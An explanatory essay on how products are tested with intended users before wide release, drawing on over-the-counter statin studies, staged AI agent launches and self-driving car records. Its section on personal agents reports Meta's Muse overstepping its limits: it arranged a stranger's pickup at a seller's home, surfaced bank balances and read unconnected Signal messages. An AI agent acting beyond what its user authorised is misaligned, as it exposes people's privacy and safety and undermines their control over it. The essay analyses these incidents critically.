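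The FDA and its advisers rejected over-the-counter sale of a 10 mg dose of lovastatin in 2000, and Merck returned with a 20 mg dose in 2005. The Hospitalist's *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* describes a study of 3,316 people in 14 shopping malls, in which 33% of those who used the drug did not know their LDL cholesterol and 55% had at least one condition that the label warned about. Many of those who chose correctly had relied on a doctor's advice. Most of the FDA's advisers did not expect buyers to consult doctors so often once the drug was in shops, and the panel voted 20–3 against approval.

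Merck then changed the label and tested it on more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop, with a pharmacist available to answer questions. About 72% made the right decision. But MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin* reports that in one group of 662 people, 439 correctly decided against the drug and only 34 correctly decided to take it. The label therefore did only slightly better than telling all 662 not to take the drug, which would have been right for at least those 439, or 66%.

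The results look worse still among the people who wanted the drug. Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen, who opposed approval, cited an FDA reviewer's finding in *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* that 75% of those who decided on their own to buy lovastatin were unsuitable for it. The advisers voted 10–2 against approval in December 2007.

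Merck's study could produce a success rate of 72% or a failure rate of 75%, depending on whom the analyst counts. The FDA's 2013 guidance lists three measures, which are the share of correct decisions among all participants, among those who choose the drug, and among those who should not take it. The guidance tells companies to choose their main measure before the study starts.

Pfizer's attempt to sell another statin, Lipitor, over the counter failed at a later step. Clinical Informatics News' *Pfizer's Failed Over-the-Counter Lipitor Trial Highlights Limits of Patient Engagement* (2015) reports that the company gave up after a 26-week study of 1,311 people. According to a company statement quoted by Drug Store News, the study did not show that people would check their cholesterol as instructed and act on the result. A comprehension or self-selection study could not have revealed this, because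 both end before anyone takes the drug.

### Screening buyers with a web application

AstraZeneca, which makes the statin rosuvastatin, tried giving consumers more help than a label can. In its TACTiC trial, people entered their medical history, medicines, cholesterol and blood pressure into a web application. The application then displayed one of three results: they could take the drug, they could not, or they should ask a doctor. Anyone who did not know their cholesterol or blood pressure received instructions for finding out, but no other help. Those who qualified could order the drug at their own expense and had to answer a shorter set of questions before each reorder.

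Clinicians interviewed the participants without knowing the application's assessments. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) reports that the clinicians agreed with the application's first assessment in 90.7% of 1,196 cases and with its final one in 98.1%. After six months, participants' LDL cholesterol had fallen by an average of 35.5%.

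The drop in cholesterol is good evidence that people took the tablets, because it does not depend on what they reported. The agreement with clinicians is weaker evidence, because someone who forgot to mention a medicine to the application might also have forgotten it in the interview. AstraZeneca funded the trial. The trial's registry entry, *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*, lists a single group of participants, so the trial cannot show how much more the application helped than an ordinary label would have.

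In December 2024 the FDA published a rule that would allow companies to sell drugs in this way. *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) applies to drugs that consumers could not choose or use correctly from the label alone. A company may sell such a drug without a prescription if it adds a step that lets consumers choose or use it correctly. The FDA's example is an online questionnaire. A program uses the answers to calculate the buyer's risk of a serious side effect and determine whether they can buy the drug.

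The company must submit a separate application and show that a label alone is not enough. After approval, it must report failures of the extra step to the FDA. The rule does not require companies to involve a pharmacist, although many commenters on the draft wanted this.

The FDA postponed the rule's start date twice, to 27 May 2025, according to *No ACNU Yet; Effective Date Delayed Again* (Livornese, 2025). According to the FDA's information page on the rule, the agency had not approved any drug under it as of July 2026.

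### The same studies for an AI tool

Suppose a company has built an AI tool that drafts tenants' replies to eviction notices. It works well for disputes about unpaid rent and badly for others. Housing lawyers have tried it for six months with few problems, and the company now wants to offer it to tenants.

A comprehension study would check whether tenants understand which disputes the tool covers and that they need to look up any court case it cites. In a self-selection study, tenants with real eviction notices, including some the tool can't handle, would decide whether to use it. A lawyer who did not know their decisions would judge whether each tenant should use the tool, and comparing those judgments with the decisions would show which tenants had been right.

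In the actual-use study, tenants would use the tool at home without help to prepare the reply they intended to send. The researchers would count the errors in that reply, and a lawyer would then correct it before it went to court so that no one lost their home because of the experiment.

Being in a study can change how carefully people work. Catlin and Brass warn that consumer studies may give idealised results because participants know they are being studied. But tenants who knew a lawyer would correct their reply might check it less.

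Some AI trials already use parts of this design. In the UK medical trial, members of the public had no expert help, but they acted out written scenarios, as in a comprehension study. People in the Fitbit study described their own symptoms, but the researchers did not score what they did next. Neither trial tested whether people could tell when they should not rely on the system at all.

That question is harder for a general chatbot than for a statin, because a chatbot has thousands of uses and no label could cover them all. A company could run these studies only for the highest-stakes uses, such as medicines, legal deadlines and large payments. It could also add a screening step like the one for statins. For example, the eviction tool might first require details about the notice, then draft a reply only if the dispute was about rent.

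The screening step would need testing too, since tenants may misread a question or give a false answer to get access. Even for drugs, what evidence is enough is not settled. *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs* (2026), the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's discussion guide for an April 2026 FDA public meeting, includes the question of what might show that an additional condition works in the real world.

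### Whom to invite

Volunteers for such studies are themselves a selected group. The trade magazine Quirk's notes that shopping malls, where companies usually run comprehension studies, attract more women and younger people than a random sample would include, and may provide few participants with low literacy. An AI company that invites sign-ups on its website would probably attract people who already like AI.

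Random invitations reduce this problem. Suppose a bank invites 1,000 randomly chosen customers to try its chatbot. At first 500 accept, and 4% of their sessions end in an uncaught failure. After a reminder and an offer of payment, another 200 accept, and their failure rate is 8%. If the 300 who never accept would have the same failure rate as the 200 who needed persuading, the rate for all 1,000 customers would be 6%. Open sign-up might have attracted only people like the first 500.

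The 300 could still differ from anyone who took part. For this reason, the FDA's 2013 guidance asks companies to report what share of screened people enrolled and, if possible, who declined and why.

Inviting customers at random also gives the bank a comparison group. Customers not yet invited will keep using the phone line, so the bank can check whether the chatbot leads to more mistaken payments. It should compare everyone it invited, including those who declined, with everyone it has not invited. If it compared only the chatbot's users with everyone else, the results would again reflect the difference between keen and reluctant customers.

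A random sample may contain too few people from a small, high-risk group to estimate that group's failure rate precisely. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers have never used a chatbot, and 9% of these beginners' sessions fail, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. A random sample of 1,000 customers with one session each would include about 50 beginners, and the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate would run from about 1% to 17%. If the bank instead recruited 400 beginners and 600 others, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 12%.

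This is called oversampling. It distorts the overall rate, which would be 3.9% in the bank's sample, but weighting the beginners back to 5% corrects it to 0.9%. The weights are reliable here because the bank knows its customers and chose the sample itself.

Oversampling is most useful if the company publishes a separate failure rate for each group. A charity whose clients are mostly beginners could then see that the 9% failure rate applies to them. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA asks for results by literacy, age, sex, race and high-risk conditions.

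The guidance also requires the company to choose a target beforehand, and the study succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above it. If the target is 90% and 93% of participants decide correctly, a study of 400 people passes, because its interval starts at about 90.5%. A study of 100 people fails, because its interval starts at about 88%. An AI company could apply the same standard to each group, so that good results from experts could not hide poor results from beginners.

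### Cost and delay

Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Seeks Relaxed FDA Oversight to Move Drugs to Over Counter* (2026) reports that drug companies find the consumer-study process costly, lengthy and unpredictable, and that the manufacturer Perrigo wants the FDA to accept comprehension data as sufficient. The case of lovastatin is a good reason for the FDA not to do this for every drug, because people understood the individual facts on the label but often chose wrongly.

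A simpler drug may need less testing. MedBen quotes Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, as saying in April 2026 that it was "just not common sense" to require, for every non-prescription pill, a study of whether people can read the instructions and take it correctly. The same reasoning would exempt an AI tool that suggests birthday messages from testing with its future users, but not one that answers eviction notices.

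AI studies can also be much cheaper than drug studies. Payments to participants in the UK medical trial totalled only about £2,900, although the researchers' and doctors' time would have cost far more.

The delay can do harm if the product is good. In 2005, the FDA's advisers accepted that lovastatin was safe and effective at the proposed dose, and the panel's chair, who voted for approval, pointed out that the vast majority of people at risk were getting no treatment. Several of those who voted against approval would have accepted a compromise in which pharmacists advised buyers. Britain already sold another statin this way, with pharmacists taking each buyer through a questionnaire. An AI company could similarly offer the eviction tool through advice centres while it tests whether tenants can use it alone.

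AI models also change faster than drugs. TACTiC ran from July 2021 to March 2023, and a developer may release several models in that time. But AI trials can be shorter, because many AI tasks take less than an hour, while a statin takes weeks to lower cholesterol. The UK medical trial collected its data in about three months. Its results appeared in a journal more than a year later, but a company could act on its own results without waiting for publication.

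A company could keep a panel of intended users and repeat a short test with each new model. It would need to replace some panel members regularly, because people who have tested five models are no longer beginners. Some findings may also apply to later models. For example, people in the UK medical trial chose almost at random among a chatbot's suggestions, and users may keep doing so even when a new model offers better ones.

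### Harms too rare for a trial

None of TACTiC's 1,196 participants had a serious reaction to rosuvastatin. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 400 over six months, or 2,500 serious reactions among a million users. No affordable trial could rule out a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

A trial can, however, measure behaviour that makes a rare harm more likely, even if nobody is harmed during the trial. In 2005 the FDA's advisers worried that lovastatin might harm a foetus. The shopping-mall study produced no new signs of serious harm, but it showed the advisers that about 41% of users were women and that about 38% of those women were under the label's minimum age of 55. About 16% of all users were therefore women too young for the drug, some of them young enough to become pregnant.

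In AI trials, researchers can plant errors. They might give novices a coding agent that works on a copy of a company's files, and have it propose deleting the customer database. If 40% of the novices refuse, the developer can combine that catch rate with an estimate of how often the real system makes the error. If it does so once in 100,000 tasks, users like these would approve about six deletions per million tasks.

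The true catch rate may be lower, because people who see several planted errors in an afternoon are likely to become more suspicious than people who have seen none for a year. Planted errors also cover only the failures researchers have thought of.

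## Gradual release and the case of driving automation

Besides testing with intended users, developers rely on gradual release, also called iterative deployment. If each group of users resembles the next, the bias from early adopters should shrink at every step without anyone having to calculate it.

In the invented example, experts had an uncaught failure rate of 0.5% and novices 9%. Suppose the experts' share of tasks falls from 80% to 20% in three steps instead of one.

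| Experts' share of tasks | Overall rate of uncaught failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 3.9% |
| 40% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 7.3% |

Results from each stage still understate the risk of the next, but by a factor of at most 1.8, compared with 3.3 for a single jump. A developer who had decided to stop at 5% would stop at the third stage. The steady rise would also warn the developer.

### The case for releasing in stages

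OpenAI argues that AI improves in a series of steps, so developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It previously expected artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, and thought people could only practise for it by treating weaker systems with extra caution. It now holds that releasing a system helps safety by revealing problems while they are still manageable.

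OpenAI has some evidence for this. After giving developers access to its models for two years, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It similarly concluded from the long-running model it paused in 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

OpenAI now cites GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of the older, more cautious approach. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*, OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disputes this, arguing that the GPT-2 release was itself incremental and that OpenAI shared what it learned at each stage. But the stages were successively larger versions of the model, which can show how risk changes with model size but reveal less about how it changes with the people using the model.

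Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions would then have time to learn from low-stakes use before relying on AI for anything more serious. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the products built on it, early adoption, and the later stage when people adapt to the technology. He also points out that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

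Critiques such as *AI is Not Normal Technology* reject the comparison with past technologies. The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. US health care businesses already use AI about as often as other businesses, but the riskiest tasks within such industries may still be changing slowly.

### Three ways the argument can fail

Adoption can jump between groups that have little in common, as when a developer starts with programmers and then switches a product on for everyone with an account. Without an intermediate group, the developer can't observe how the failure rate is changing and again sees only the jump from 2.2% to 7.3%.

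The model can also change between stages. OpenAI's argument depends on successive models being similar enough that lessons from one apply to the next, and the company does not assume that they will be.

Finally, some harms appear only after long use or when many people use the same system at once. A person who gradually stops checking an agent's work may have no trouble for a year. If thousands of agents try to book the same cheap flight, together they may overwhelm the airline's website, even if each behaves exactly as it did in a small trial.

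### Personal agents reach the public

The spread of personal agents in late 2026 tests the optimistic argument. These agents work in the background, connect to a person's accounts, and can send emails or make purchases. Earlier agents mostly did software work for people who had sought them out.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) says the company built it for billions of people, with "no technical experience required". *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an account by 21 October. A quarter of them used it every day. Their most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying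 more than either company had expected.

This is close to the jump that critics of gradual release fear. Ten million accounts in 43 days is an average of about 230,000 new accounts a day. At that rate, if Meta took two weeks to discover and fix a fault, more than 3 million people would have joined in the meantime. Meta had promoted Muse to the users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so the people who joined were unlikely to resemble the programmers who were most of the users in the earlier record. They may still have been early adopters in some respects, since they chose to try an agent within weeks of its launch.

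OpenAI moved more gradually with its agents, Dots. In September it offered them only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. In November it tested them with selected ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and on 2 December it opened them to all Plus subscribers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that the company limited the first release of Dots because they needed a lot of computing power and because a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. But *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company credited improvements in efficiency when it expanded access. OpenAI may also have checked the failure rate before expanding, though its public explanation does not show that it did. A release stage that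 ends when efficiency improves can end before anyone has learned enough.

On the day Plus subscribers gained access, Dots also became able to sign in to websites with stored passwords, and Plus subscribers in the United States could start approving purchases through ChatGPT. If failures rose in December, it would be hard to tell whether the new users or the new permissions had caused the increase.

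OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots are enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's plan for large organisations. Employees there will have an agent in their workspace without asking for one, so they may resemble the general workforce much more than the September subscribers did.

### What is known about the agents' failures

No one appears to have published a failure rate for Muse or Dots, overall or by type of user. The public evidence consists of individual incidents.

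In September a man asked Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that the agent negotiated a price, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used an authorisation he had already given. *Fortune* covered the case three weeks later in Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, so anyone counting news articles would count this failure at least twice.

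The largest collection of reports comes from Meta's own staff. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions. Muse sent one employee two bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing, although he had never discussed banking with it. It reminded another to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not connected.

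Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said the model had made up many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people. Its testers did reproduce the access to Signal messages, using permissions that people grant when setting up Muse.

Two dozen posts cannot give a failure rate, because nobody outside Meta knows how many employees used Muse or how often. The employees also differ from the public in at least two ways. They have an internal group where they can report problems to the people building the agent. They also use different software. Meta told TechCrunch that its employees often see features and behaviour unavailable to the public, as relayed by Сизов (2026) in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*. The posts may therefore include faults that Meta fixed before other users could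 encounter them.

The Signal case is still informative about less technical users. An employee of a technology company did not realise that Muse could read her phone's notifications, and a colleague found that Android phones allowed this by default. People with less technical knowledge would probably be no more likely to notice.

Meta and OpenAI have both tried to rely less on the user's vigilance. Meta's Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or requires the user's approval. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried that asking too often may lead people to approve everything by reflex. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar combination of rules set by the user and a separate check before the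 agent acts. If these checks work well, newcomers could have fewer uncaught failures than the expert users of earlier agents, but neither company has published the figures that would show this.

The websites and phones that agents use are changing too. Paul reports that some banks and retailers have begun to block agents, and that Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over what agents can read. A failure rate measured in September would reflect websites and phones that have since changed in response to the agents.

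### Tesla's release to its safest drivers first

Driving automation has a longer history of staged release, and regulators can require companies to report crashes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver therefore supervises the system, as a programmer supervises a coding agent.

Tesla released a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2020 to a small number of customers whom its chief executive, Elon Musk, described as "expert & careful drivers". A year later it began admitting drivers based on their Safety Score, which fell when they braked hard, turned aggressively, followed other cars too closely, triggered collision warnings or ignored Autopilot's alerts to pay attention. Tesla started with drivers who had a perfect score of 100 and gradually lowered the threshold.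 In November 2022 it opened the test to any owner in North America who had paid for FSD.

The gradual release deliberately started with safer drivers, so its first stages were a poor guide to the last. Drivers who catch 99% of the software's dangerous errors would have ten times as many uncaught failures as drivers who catch 99.9%, although a passenger would find it hard to see the difference in attention. The Safety Score mostly measured how people drove without the software, so it may not have selected the people who were best at supervising it.

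Recalls by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, show some of what went wrong at each stage.

| Date of recall | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 11,704 | False collision warnings and unexpected braking after an update |
| February 2022 | 53,822 | Cars could roll slowly through some stop signs |
| February 2023 | 362,758 | Unsafe behaviour at junctions, such as going straight on from a turning lane |

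The first recall shows gradual release working as intended. Drivers reported the braking problem soon after the update, and Tesla withdrew the software within about a day, while few cars had it. The second recall is less reassuring. The software had included rolling stops since October 2020, and Tesla knew of no crashes they had caused, but a crash-free record with careful drivers did not make them safe or legal.

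More serious reports came after FSD reached ordinary owners. In spring 2024 Tesla gave US owners with compatible cars a free one-month trial, which brought in people who had never chosen to pay for it. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another into 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. Those reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

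These reports don't prove that later drivers supervised FSD less well. Far more cars were using it, so even a constant failure rate would have produced more crashes, and Tesla had rewritten much of the software in the meantime. To separate these causes, an analyst would need the miles driven and number of crashes for each group of drivers and each software version. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, but its data do not include miles driven, and Tesla has asked the agency to withhold the software version and description of each crash, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for each stage.

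Evidence on Tesla's older Autopilot system suggests that driver supervision matters a good deal. An NHTSA investigation of the system, closed in April 2024, found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

### Why average driving is a poor comparison

In its own crash figures for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, compared with one per 702,000 miles for US drivers on average. On these figures, driving with Autopilot looks nine times as safe.

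Teslas driven without Autopilot had one crash per 993,000 miles. Comparing Autopilot with these cars reduces its advantage from 9 times to 6.4 times. Most of the remaining advantage could come from where and when people use the system. Drivers tend to use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and turn it off when driving becomes difficult. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages and found that Autopilot's apparent advantage largely disappeared.

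The two figures also count different events. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure includes police-reported crashes too mild to trigger one. And because drivers correct some of Autopilot's errors, Tesla's figure does not measure how often the software would crash without them.

### Robotaxis and their choice of roads

A robotaxi company has much more control over each stage of release. Passengers don't supervise the car, so their skill hardly affects whether it crashes. The company chooses the streets, weather and hours in which the car operates, and it can relax these limits one at a time. Alphabet's Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It didn't carry the public on freeways until November 2025, after testing freeway rides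 with its own employees.

The composition effect here comes from roads rather than users, and analysts can measure roads better than attention. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (39% to 99%) because such crashes are rare. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common.

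Comparing robotaxis with human drivers in the same city is not enough, because robotaxis spend more of their time in busy central districts than most drivers do. Chen and colleagues (2024) adjusted the human crash rate for where Waymo's cars drove within each county. In San Francisco, this raised the human rate by between 10% and 47%, depending on the severity of the crash. A simple comparison with the county average would have made the robotaxis look worse than they were, the opposite of Tesla's error.

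Waymo researchers led both studies, but insurance data support their findings. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The advantage was only slightly smaller against newer cars with modern safety features, so the older cars in the comparison were not the main reason for it.

These results are weak evidence about freeways, which Kusano and colleagues' comparison did not cover, and about deaths. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of US drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016.

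### Failures that appeared after expansion

Even carefully staged robotaxi releases have run into new problems. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin then reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars in December.

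School buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district could count violations in which nobody was hurt. The same failure may have occurred in earlier cities without anyone recording it. The problem may have come to light after the expansion because the new city had better records, not because its buses were harder to recognise.

A second failure depended on scale. When much of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road near dark traffic lights. Waymo said its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage produced so many requests at once that replies were delayed and cars blocked traffic. A fleet of ten cars could have avoided these delays. Personal agents that refer difficult cases to a person have a similar weakness, because a change to a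 website's checkout page can leave all of them needing help at the same time.

Gradual release depends heavily on honest reporting between stages. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Once the state learned of the dragging, it suspended the driverless permit for Cruise's whole fleet, in part because the company had not been open with officials about what happened.

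### What makes one stage informative about the next

A release stage is most useful when it already includes some of the people or settings planned for the next one. OpenAI's November test with selected Plus subscribers did this, and it would have been even more informative if the company had invited them at random. The developer has to count the new group separately, no matter how long a record it has from Pro subscribers.

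Changing one thing at a time also helps. Waymo's employees could try freeways in a city where the cars already drove. OpenAI could have offered stored passwords to its existing Dots users first and admitted the new subscribers a few weeks later. If a developer has to change the model and the users at the same time, it can keep some existing users on the old version and compare the two.

Each stage has to last long enough for people to discover its failures. Someone may notice an agent's mistaken purchase only when the card bill arrives a month later. At Muse's average pace, about 7 million more people would have joined by then. A developer can admit people more slowly to the uses whose failures take longest to discover, such as payments, while letting everyone use the agent for restaurant suggestions.

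The decision to expand a release should depend on a limit chosen beforehand, and the developer must be able to withdraw what it has released. Tesla could reverse a faulty update within a day, and California could suspend Cruise's permit. But withdrawing an agent does not recall the emails it has sent, so releases that allow irreversible actions should expand in smaller stages than those that allow only reversible ones.

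The record of a gradual release needs to include the errors that people caught. If Tesla published how often drivers in each group took over to prevent a crash, outsiders could see whether a low crash rate came from the software or from the drivers. For an AI agent, the equivalent is how often users refuse a proposed action or reverse it afterwards. Few crashes and many takeovers in a group suggest that crashes could become more common when less attentive people get the same software.
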